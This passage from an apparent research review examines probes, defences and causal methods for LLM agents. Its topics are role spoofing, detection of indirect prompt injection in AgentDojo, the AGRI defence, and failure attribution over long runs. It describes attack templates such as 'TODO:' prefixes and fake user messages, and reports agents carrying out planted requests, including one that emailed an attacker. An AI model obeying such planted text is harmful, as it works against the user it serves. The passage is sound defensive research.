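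An experiment outside prompt injection gives clearer evidence that models use such representations. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) identifies coordinates that mark a model's own messages. Adding them to a user's message was enough to make the model claim it had written the message. Twelve of the 25 models in the study had no such marker, so this also varies between models.

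### Whether label and style have to share a representation

A single probe can't show that a model has lost track of the label, so even the claim that label and style share a representation in the models tested needs care. Suppose an activation has two entries. The reasoning label adds (1, 1), the user label adds nothing, and writing in the style of reasoning adds (0, 5). A probe trained on neutral text would learn to add the entries and classify the text as reasoning whenever the sum exceeds 1. It would then misclassify user text written in the style of reasoning, even though the first entry still depends only on the label.

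| Text | Activation | Sum of entries | Probe's answer | First entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, user label | (0, 0) | 0 | User | 0 |
| Neutral, reasoning label | (1, 1) | 2 | Reasoning | 1 |
| Reasoning style, user label | (0, 5) | 5 | Reasoning | 0 |
| Reasoning style, reasoning label | (1, 6) | 7 | Reasoning | 1 |

The probe gets the third row wrong, as the real probes did with the tomato conversation. But the first entry gives the correct label in every row, and a later layer could read it. Because the probe was trained on neutral text, it didn't learn to ignore style. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two representations may only overlap.

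To find out whether real models represent a text's role label separately from its style, researchers could train a probe on text in every style under every label. If the probe correctly identified the label of reasoning-style text under the user label, the model would have the right information but fail to use it. Models' behaviour suggests that at least some of this information survives. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows that how often models point out an error in the same text depends on its role label.

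The transformer architecture doesn't force a model to combine a message's role label with its style when identifying the speaker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that two layers are enough to track roles from special tokens alone. An attention head could look back to the marker that opened the current message and retrieve the role name written after it, much as in an induction circuit. This circuit would not use style, so an attacker would have to produce the special token to change the role it retrieves.

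Training may never produce such a circuit, though, because other methods work nearly as well on the training data. Labels and style agree in almost every ordinary conversation, so a model that guesses the role from style is rarely wrong. charlescye also suspects that models learn to recognise speakers by style during pretraining, when they read large amounts of text before developers teach them to follow instructions, and that later training has trouble overriding this.

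A model that resists attacks better may still be judging who is speaking by style. By mid-2026, the leading closed models mostly resisted the attack devised by Ye and colleagues, who think these models learned to distrust text whose style differs slightly from that of their own reasoning.

The overlap therefore looks like a product of training. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary conversations and another on conversations where style and label often conflict and only the label determines the right response. If the second copy still followed the label when given unfamiliar styles and attacks, and editing only its label representation changed whose instructions it followed, the overlap would be avoidable. Designs that separate instructions from data before the first layer would provide another test.

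## Detecting an attack internally and obeying it anyway

An agent may obey an instruction planted in a web page even though its activations differ from those on a clean page. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found such a difference in all eight open models they tested. They argue that these models have some knowledge of attacks but often fail to act on it. The evidence that attacks leave a readable signal in the activations is strong, but whether that signal amounts to knowledge depends on what the probes detect and whether the models use it.

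### Reading exposure from the activations

The experiments used AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, a messaging service, a travel agency and an office workspace. Dong and colleagues combined these four applications with six attack templates and four system prompts, which gave 92 usable settings. One template puts "TODO:" before the attacker's request. Another wraps the request in a block presented as an important message from the user. The agent encounters the attack only if it calls a tool that reads the poisoned file or message.

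Dong and colleagues labelled each moment when an agent was about to act as positive if the latest tool result contained an attack and negative otherwise, regardless of whether the agent obeyed the attack. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything.

The training data came from eight settings in the messaging and office applications. The strictest test used 16 settings with new applications, new attack templates and new system prompts. On this test, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The models ranged in size from Qwen3.5-2B, which scored highest, to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its score on the test data, so these figures are somewhat inflated.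 The best layer varied widely, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3.

The probes needed little training data. In Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909. A GLM-5.2 probe trained on a single setting scored 0.944, compared with 0.949 for one trained on all eight. The Qwen3-8B probe also transferred to two other benchmarks (0.965) and from English to Chinese (0.940). It worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did, which suggests that it mostly detects something about the text rather than one agent's state.

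In a harder test, a language model rewrote the planted text until the agent obeyed it. The probes still detected these attacks, with an AUROC of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. The text was rewritten only to make the agent obey, so an attacker who also tried to fool the probes might evade them more often.

The signal is already present after pretraining. Dong and colleagues replayed the transcripts as plain text through versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B that had only been pretrained, and new probes on these models scored 0.964 and 0.945.

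### The knowledge–action gap

The models encode information that predicts exposure to an attack, but they don't reliably turn it into safe actions. Dong and colleagues call this mismatch the "knowledge–action gap". A more readable signal of exposure didn't go with safer behaviour, either. Qwen3-8B carried out 24.1% of the attacks it encountered, although its probe scored 0.976, while GLM-5.2 carried out only 0.4% with a probe score of 0.949.

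To see what happens between the signal and the action, Dong and colleagues examined 634 moments when Qwen3-8B had just read an attack and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 sorted the agent's reasoning and next action into three groups.

| What the judge found | Moments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but no successful defence followed | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning didn't discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
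| The reasoning rejected the attack, and the action didn't advance it | 140 | 22.1% |

The agent did not necessarily obey the attacker in the other 78% of cases, because an agent that silently ignored the attack and carried on with its user's task would also count as not discussing the risk. Dong and colleagues report that a judgement of successful defence predicted the attack's eventual failure with 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall. This implies that the attack eventually failed in about 130 of the 140 cases judged as defended, and in about 142 of the other 494. The judge saw neither the user's task nor the planted text, so it had to infer from the agent's reasoning whether an action served the attacker.

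*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found much less written recognition. The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-14B in simulated banking tasks and hijacked it in 97.4% of runs. Expressions of resistance such as "suspicious" and "should not" appeared in 6.2% of the hijacked runs. This figure isn't comparable with the 47.0%, because a keyword search misses recognition in other words, and a language model acting as judge may see recognition too readily. Models were also less certain of their next tokens in hijacked runs, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as latent hesitation. But unfamiliar text can also make the next token harder to predict, so uncertainty alone is weak evidence that a model had doubts.

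*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes an attack that made Gemma-3 leave clinical findings out of its medical answers. A judge detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from a verbal description of the model's internal state, but in only 2 of 50 from the answer. The descriptions reflected the reassuring tone and the suppression of content that the attack had imposed. The judge could therefore have detected signs that the model was complying, even if the model did not represent the instruction as an attack.

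### Supplying the missing reasoning

If an agent detects attacks internally but doesn't reason properly about them, supplying the reasoning should help. Dong and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI). When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, software writes the opening of the agent's next piece of reasoning. In this opening, the agent notes that it has just seen untrusted content that may contain a planted task, and resolves to ignore any task in that content and use it only for facts needed for the user's request. The model then continues the reasoning, and the intervention stays on for the next three turns.

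Dong and colleagues tested AGRI on the eight hardest settings in the banking and travel applications, and on tasks without attacks. They also tested a version that adds the same reasoning at every turn, regardless of the probe's score.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, always on | Attack success, AGRI | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, always on | Clean tasks completed, AGRI |
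|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The defence only modestly reduced performance on clean tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 2.7 percentage points fewer, or about eight of 291 runs, and the largest drop was 5.6 points, for Qwen3.5-9B. Two models did slightly better with the defence, and with so few runs the smaller changes could be chance. The always-on version stopped about as many attacks but disrupted far more clean tasks. The added text is therefore mainly responsible for stopping attacks, while the probe reduces the disruption of clean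 tasks.

Dong and colleagues think these results support the knowledge–action gap, because the signal becomes useful once it triggers reasoning that constrains the next action. But the added text also gives the agent a warning it may never have formed itself. A written reminder after every tool result, with no probe, reduced attack success to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B, though only to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B. A better control would add AGRI's reasoning whenever an external text filter detected an attack. If this worked as well as AGRI, AGRI's success would be evidence that timely warnings help, but not that the model had unused knowledge.

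The agent sometimes obeyed an attack even after an explicit warning. In 4,260 runs of Qwen3-8B with various probe thresholds, 108 attacks succeeded after AGRI had added its reasoning. In one of these runs, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. The agent restated this task, chose a restaurant and wrote that it would provide the details, but then sent an email to the attacker's address. This shows a gap between stated intention and action more clearly than the probe results do, because the agent wrote down its intention.

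### Whether the probes detect attacks

Researchers would have to rule out two possibilities before calling the signal knowledge. The model may store information about attacks without using it, as the invented network did with h₁. The probe may also be responding to something else that accompanies attacks, such as a longer tool result.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports this second problem in a model that chooses actions from screenshots of web pages. A probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. It separated screenshots with a banner of scrambled characters from clean ones equally well, and it couldn't distinguish the malicious banners from the scrambled ones (0.489). It could partly distinguish malicious banners from harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have detected some of their meaning. The test set contained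 only 20 tasks, so these comparisons are quite uncertain.

For attacks in text, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on four numbers, such as the length of the prompt, without using the model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. But the classifier had an unfair advantage, because one of its numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero unless someone has added an attack. A system monitoring real agents wouldn't have a clean version to compare with.

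Dong and colleagues reply that this study used only 80 recorded tasks. They trained probes on datasets of increasing size and used the gap between training and test scores as a measure of reliance on shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the datasets grew, which is good evidence that the probes did not memorise quirks of the training examples. It can't rule out a shortcut that works in both the training and test data, because that would raise both scores.

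Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found shortcuts of this kind when they ran Dong and colleagues' procedure on six open models. They trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool results. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on new applications without access to the models. Length helps because attacks usually add text, and position helps because an agent that hasn't yet called a tool can't have read an attack, so the first moment of every run is a negative example.

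Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment. The first left out the attack, the second kept the attack's formatting but replaced the request with a harmless notice, and the third contained an instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained new probes with the first two versions among the negative examples. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A good probe would have low numbers in the first three rows and high numbers in the last.

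| What the agent had just read | Original probe, familiar applications | Original probe, new applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same material without the attack | 80% | 70% | 17% | 6% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 94% | 11% | 10% |
| An instruction for a human reader | 90% | 82% | 33% | 15% |
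| The attack without its special format | 98% | 95% | 96% | 58% |

The original probes did respond partly to the attack itself, usually scoring an attack higher than the same material without it. Their median AUROC was 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones, compared with 0.98 and 0.92 for the retrained probes. But the original probes had high false alarm rates, so a score above 0.5 is weak evidence that the model has detected an attack. AGRI uses the same threshold, so it may often add its warning to harmless runs.

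Even the retrained probes don't show that a model recognises attacks as attacks. Kale and Vishwanath built a simple classifier from the words in the latest tool result, and it distinguished attacks from their clean versions at least as well as the probes. A model has to carry information about the words it reads, so we would expect a probe to recover a difference that is plain in those words. AgentDojo also reuses attacker accounts, which could help any detector in familiar applications.

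A probe can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that dataset shortcuts cause the whole drop, because removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the results. Dong and colleagues' success on two other benchmarks partly addresses this criticism, although those benchmarks may contain similar position and length cues.

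Dong and colleagues also tried to identify what their probes had captured. They added a question to the start of the agent's reasoning, which asked whether a particular statement was true, and measured the probability of each answer. They did this for 128 statements and scored each one as

B = √(|ρ| × max(0, 2G − 1))

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the model's belief in the statement and the probe's score, and G is the AUROC when that belief alone is used to predict exposure. A statement scores highly only if belief in it both correlates with the probe's score and predicts exposure. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring statement was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. Belief in this statement predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.947, but the statement's overall score was 0.613, which implies a correlation with the probe of only about 0.42.

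The statement "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first in any model, and it ranked 87th in Gemma-4-31B. A probe that detects exposure may therefore not be detecting a belief that an attack is under way. The questions could also lead the agent to make a judgement it wouldn't otherwise have made, as may have happened when AISI questioned Mythos 5 about its target.

### Signals of an attack and signals of obedience

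A probe that detects exposure to an attack can't explain why some attacks succeed and others fail, since the agent is exposed in both cases. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey therefore tested five detectors separately on successful and failed attacks. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, and 800 succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B and 569 against Gemma-4-26B. They compared both the successful and the failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

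One of the detectors, *Attention Tracker* (2024), measures whether an attack draws the model's attention away from the user's task. At the last token of the prompt, it adds up how much attention a head pays to the user's task, A(I), and to the outside data, A(D). The head's focus score is

FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.1 to the data, its focus score is 0.75. If an attack reverses these amounts, the score falls to 0.25. The method averages the scores of heads whose focus clearly dropped under attack in a set of synthetic examples. It treats a low average as a sign of an attack.

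The other four detectors were Dong and colleagues' exposure probe; a role probe that measures how much the outside text resembles a system prompt; a probe on the output of the Jacobian lens; and PIShield, a linear probe designed to separate clean prompts from prompts with injections. The table lists each detector's AUROC.

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
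|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the Jacobian lens probe mainly detect whether the model recognises an attack, and that recognition can help it refuse. Attention Tracker measures something closer to the attack's influence, because a model can't carry out a planted request unless information from that request reaches the response. A researcher who used PIShield to look for the cause of obedience might therefore find a representation that is strongest when the agent resists. Removing that representation could make the agent more likely to obey the attack.

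A detector's purpose doesn't fully explain the pattern. The exposure probe and PIShield are both linear probes trained to detect an injection at the end of the prompt, yet one did better on successful attacks and the other on failed ones. Differences in their training data could account for this. A study by Qin and colleagues, which Gupta and Tembey cite, gives stronger support for separating an injection's presence from its success. Its injection detector had an AUROC of 1.000, but the detector's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success reached 0.953.

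Successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in their wording. To obtain more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, which included an extra sentence telling the model to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. These versions made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks, so a detector could have favoured successful attacks by responding to the extra sentence. That can't explain the whole pattern, because Attention Tracker favoured successful attacks just as strongly on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks included the sentence.

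Attention Tracker is also less reliable in realistic agent tasks. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on AgentDojo in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. Its AUROC averaged 0.57 across five models, compared with 0.97 on a set of short prompts. In the model they examined most closely, about 42% of heads attended relatively more to the user's task when an attack was present, and Attention Tracker discards these heads. A classifier that used every head reached 0.94, but it was trained on AgentDojo itself. The AgentDojo test had 51 examples and didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. AgentDojo's tool results are also long and structured, whereas Gupta and Tembey put a clear label between the task and the outside text. Attention might still separate successful attacks from failed ones in some agent tasks, but the heads that Attention Tracker selects from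 synthetic examples may be the wrong ones.

### Testing whether a signal affects obedience

None of these comparisons shows that what a detector measures causes the model to obey. Attention to the attacker's text could rise because the model is retrieving the details of a request it has already chosen to follow. A model also has to attend to an attack to warn its user about it. Gupta and Tembey call for tests that use matched attacks and causal interventions.

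One such test would reduce selected heads' attention to the planted text without changing their attention to the rest of the page. As a control, researchers would reduce the same heads' attention to a harmless passage of equal length. If only the first change made the agent obey the attack less often, and the agent could still summarise the page, those heads would be part of how the attack takes effect. Directions computed from hijacked and unhijacked runs, like the one that worked for Yu and colleagues, are also worth testing.

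The claim that models have knowledge of attacks needs its own test. Researchers could train a probe with Kale and Vishwanath's harmless versions and use it to remove the exposure direction from an agent that normally resists. If the agent began to obey, it would have been using that signal to resist. Researchers could then strengthen the same direction in an agent that normally obeys, without adding any text to its reasoning. If that agent began to resist, its original signal was probably too weak to control the action. If it kept obeying even though the same method worked on the first agent, the fault would more likely be in how its later layers use the signal.

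## Failures that build up over many steps

A planted instruction can ruin a run in a single step, but many failures develop more slowly. An agent may misread a page early on, base its plan on that misreading, and take an obviously wrong action only much later. Goal drift can also build up this way. To explain such a failure, a researcher first has to find the step where it began.

### How one mistake leads to others

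Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

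A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Some of this could come from differences between runs, since a hard task produces many errors even if none of them causes another. But even if half the runs had an error rate of 1% and the other half 90%, with errors independent within each run, the ratio would be only 9.7. Real runs are unlikely to differ that much, so some errors probably do cause later ones.

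Invalid actions were the most common mistakes. A language model judge attributed most of them to earlier errors, and failures mostly began with errors in reasoning and planning. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, found instead that web agents struggle most with carrying out the individual steps of a plan. The two findings are compatible because a rarer error can cause the most frequent one in a run.

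### Three assumptions that agents violate

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by Aghzal and colleagues, argues that standard methods rest on three assumptions that agents violate. In one example, an agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but that action was not available on the page. Clicking "Shop" would have been valid.

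Localizability is the assumption that the cause lies in a few components and a few positions in the input. It holds well for grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a researcher can change "keys" to "key" and trace the effect of that one word. It may not hold in the CarMax run, where the imaginary search box could come from the wording of the task, the list of actions, or an earlier step where the agent used a real search box. Many heads and layers might also each contribute a little.

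Comparing one run with another assumes stationarity, meaning that the inputs keep the same distribution. But each time the CarMax agent clicks something, it gets a new page, a new list of actions and a longer history. A successful run and a failed one then differ in many ways at once, so patching between them no longer isolates one cause. The wrong decision may also have come several steps before the visible failure, so a researcher who examines only the step where the failure appears could miss it.

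The third assumption is that everything relevant happens inside the model. If the agent does click "Shop", the same computation could lead to a list of cars one day and a maintenance notice another. Rahman and colleagues provide evidence that the environment's response matters. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment gave detailed feedback, while agents in a terminal noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck without such feedback.

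Some of these problems are more serious than others for explaining an agent's actions. A website can affect the model's next action only through the text it adds to the context, so researchers can explain each action even if they cannot predict its outcome. They can also save the context at one step and rerun the model from there, as Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5, which removes much of the difficulty with changing inputs. But saving the context does not make causes more local, and the assumption that causes are local is the one the web agent most directly tests.

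### Invented elements on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 website tasks, with at most ten steps each. 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list it had to choose from.

The logit lens showed which words the middle and late layers favoured. Layers 21 to 27 settled on words from the page before a valid action, but on general labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" before an invented one. At layer 24 the leading word was often the Chinese for "search". The model therefore seems to have formed a general idea of searching and then chosen an English word for it, instead of copying a label from the page.

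Aghzal and colleagues looked for the components responsible by disrupting them one at a time in cases where the model had chosen a valid action. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and added noise to each attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but most of those actions were garbled, such as a long string of zeros, unlike the plausible search boxes the model invented by itself.

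They also changed several components together. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of feed-forward layers 22 to 24. It repaired 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Tripling the output of the heads in layers 22 and 27 repaired 5.9% and broke 27.6%, according to the position paper's appendix. The paper's main table gives the broken share as 21.7%, which the appendix lists as the net loss after subtracting the repairs. The November 2026 version corrects the main table.

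The table below converts these rates into counts, assuming that they apply to all 675 invented and 1,396 valid actions.

| Heads tripled | Invented actions repaired | Valid actions broken | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | 60 | 34 | 26 fewer |
| Layers 22 and 27, uncorrected rate | 40 | 303 | 263 more |
| Layers 22 and 27, corrected rate | 40 | 385 | 345 more |

Valid actions outnumber invented ones by about two to one in the full data. With those proportions, the best combination would reduce the share of invalid actions only from 32.6% to 31.3%, while the other would raise it to about 49%. The best combination was also the best of 44 listed settings, only 11 of which would reduce the total number of errors with those proportions. The actual tests were smaller. The percentages in the appendix are consistent with 528 invented and 591 valid actions, which would mean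 that the best combination repaired 47 invented actions and broke 14 valid ones.

Steering along the probe direction worked far better, with a repair rate of 85%. Under the new list format, the repair rate fell to 58%, while the breakage rate stayed at 7%. Both repair rates are based on few cases, apparently 41 in the original format and 31 in the new one.

This success complicates the claim that the cause is spread out, because changing one direction, at one layer and one position, reversed most of the errors. Aghzal and colleagues accept that the direction has a causal role at that position, but say they still don't know which components or parts of the input produce it.

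The successful steering was applied at the start of the selector, the part of an action that identifies a page element, while the combinations of heads and layers were tested slightly later, at the start of the label inside the selector. Steering at that later point repaired at most 46% of invented actions, and in doing so broke at least 10% of valid ones. Part of the gap between 8.9% and 85% may therefore come from searching for components after the model had largely made its choice.

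### Which part of the prompt matters

Aghzal and colleagues next studied cases where the model had invented an element whose label began with "Search". They added random noise to one part of the input and measured the probability that the model would still write "Search". They then restored the original activations, one layer and position at a time.

| Part with noise | Probability of "Search" | Best recovery, whole activation | Best recovery, attention layer | Best recovery, feed-forward layer |
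|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of selector | 0.682 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

The action list clearly influences the error, but it is probably much longer than the other two parts, so adding noise to all of it disturbs the input more. The recovery of 0.360 is weak evidence of where the cause lies, because it came from the last layer. No attention head can move information between positions after that layer, so the restored activation was almost certainly the one that produces the next token. Restoring it would bring back the original prediction wherever the cause lay. The small recoveries from single attention and feed-forward layers are better evidence that several layers contribute.

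Knowing that the action list matters is not enough to identify which of its properties leads to an invented element. If a prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, replacing the tower with the Colosseum changes the answer from Paris to Rome, but no comparable swap is known for the action list.

The November version adds an experiment on valid actions. In about half of these actions, the agent reused a label from an earlier step. When Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the action list in these cases, the agent recovered the label from its history. The part of the prompt that determines an action therefore varies from step to step, and averaging over many steps can hide this variation.

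Aghzal and colleagues also tried to make matched pairs of runs by removing the valid action that the model had chosen and running it again. The model invented an element in 38% of cases, and they report that it chose another valid action in the rest. By the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28.1% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half of their words. They conclude that such runs can't be compared after a single step.

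But at the step where the researchers removed the action, the prompts still differ by only one entry in the list. In 38% of pairs, one prompt leads to a valid action and the other to an invented one. Researchers could patch activations between the two prompts in each of these pairs before the runs diverge. The results would apply only to errors that arise when a good option is missing, but they would come from a controlled comparison, which is supposedly impossible with agents.

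The November version makes a narrower claim than the position paper. It drops the assumption that everything relevant is inside the model. It also drops the distinction between surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket, and trajectory-level failures, which develop over several steps. The position paper used invented elements as its example of a trajectory-level failure, which was questionable because the error is visible in one action and a probe can predict it from one prompt. The experiments are largely the same, and the new conclusion is that current tools can detect and redirect the agent's decision but can't explain how it arises.

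### Labelling each step by its chance of success

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) tried to follow whole trajectories by labelling each step. They used two text-based simulations: ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out simple experiments, and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It searched sensibly at first, then claimed that the roll was in a drawer that didn't exist.

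To judge step t, Kaur and colleagues let the agent continue from there several times and averaged the final rewards. This average, rₜ, estimates how well the run will end. They then compared it with rewards from a calibration set of steps already classed as successful or failing:

p_success = (number of successful steps with reward ≤ rₜ + 1) / (number of successful steps + 1)

p_failure = (number of failing steps with reward ≥ rₜ + 1) / (number of failing steps + 1)

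Both formulas add 1 to the count in the numerator. A step counts as successful if p_success is at least 0.1 and p_failure is below 0.1, and as failing if the reverse is true. Suppose rₜ is 0.8 and there are 99 calibration steps of each kind. If 39 successful steps have rewards of 0.8 or less and four failing steps have rewards of 0.8 or more, p_success is 0.40 and p_failure is 0.05, so the step counts as successful. If both values were above 0.1, the step would get no label.

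This technique, conformal prediction, limits the chance of labelling a successful step as failing, or a failing step as successful, to 10%. The guarantee requires new steps to come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, a form of stationarity that agents tend to violate. It applies to the labels, not to any probe trained on them.

Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step, and they report results for four layers at steps 2 to 10. Accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones, and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. Each probe seems to have been tested on very few examples. Every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples, and the scores for step 10 of unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks are all either 50% or 100%.

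The probes show that one activation per step can carry information about how a run is going. But much of this information could come directly from the transcript. For example, an agent that has skipped a required instruction is likely to fail, and a classifier that reads only the text might detect the skipped instruction equally well.

The evidence from steering is weaker. Kaur and colleagues added a success direction once, at step 3, because successful and failing ScienceWorld runs began to diverge there. This raised accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for sampling several runs and keeping the best, and 4.2% and 6.8% for two methods of further training. They call their result competitive because steering takes much less compute, but a gain this small should be compared with the effect of adding a random direction.

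Kaur and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that was nearly three years old when their paper appeared. They had trained it on expert demonstrations from each simulation. Their results may therefore reflect what this training added, and a current general-purpose agent might represent its progress differently.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A different experiment provides better evidence that a few components can matter even when the input is a long trajectory. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models transcripts of other agents' failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained linear probes on the models' activations to identify that step.

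For Qwen2.5-7B, the best prompt identified the right step in 14% of short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and a probe did so in 48%. In longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, the rates were 7% and 29%. The long set seems to have had only 28 test transcripts, so those rates correspond to two and eight correct answers.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for two groups of attention heads, choosing at most five for each. "Locator" heads attend most to the failing step, and "writer" heads have a strong direct effect on the step number in the answer. For each new transcript, the researchers chose a step by a vote of the locator heads, based on their attention, and added to the writer heads a vector that favoured that step's number. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 30% on short transcripts and 11% on long ones. The accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B rose from 22% to 35% on short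 transcripts and from 7% to 25% on long ones.

A few attention heads can therefore carry useful information about a trajectory of many steps. But the intervention adds a connection that the unmodified model may not have, so it doesn't explain how the model normally answers. The models were also reading about other agents' mistakes, and the heads that locate a mistake in a transcript may not be the ones that cause a mistake when the model acts.

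### What a failed search for a local cause can show

Aghzal and colleagues take the failure of their interventions on heads and layers as a sign that the cause is distributed. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar search for the cause of a model's susceptibility to appeals to authority, which a monitor could detect. Seven patching tests found no small set of components responsible, but the paper leaves open whether the cause is distributed or the methods were too limited to find it.

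Standard methods can miss a local cause, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows directly. It studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing "Mary". Removing them reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A researcher who removed one head at a time would have badly underestimated the group's effect.

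Patching has a related weakness, which is that removing a component from a successful run and restoring it in a failed run can give different results. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to make an agent choose a valid action. Removing one from a successful run has no effect, because the other still works, but restoring one in a failed run repairs the action completely. If the agent needs both heads, removing one breaks the action and restoring one has no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two results an interaction effect, which is −1 when either head is enough and +1 when both are necessary.

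Interactions matter more when the two prompts differ more. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues changed a single word from singular to plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by removal and by restoration gave almost the same order (correlation 0.996). On another task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. Aghzal and colleagues made a large change by adding noise to a web agent's whole action list, then restored single components, so they could easily have missed heads that work only in combination.

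Even if a search finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, other circuits may reproduce it too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes small networks in which several different circuits reproduce the same behaviour without error.

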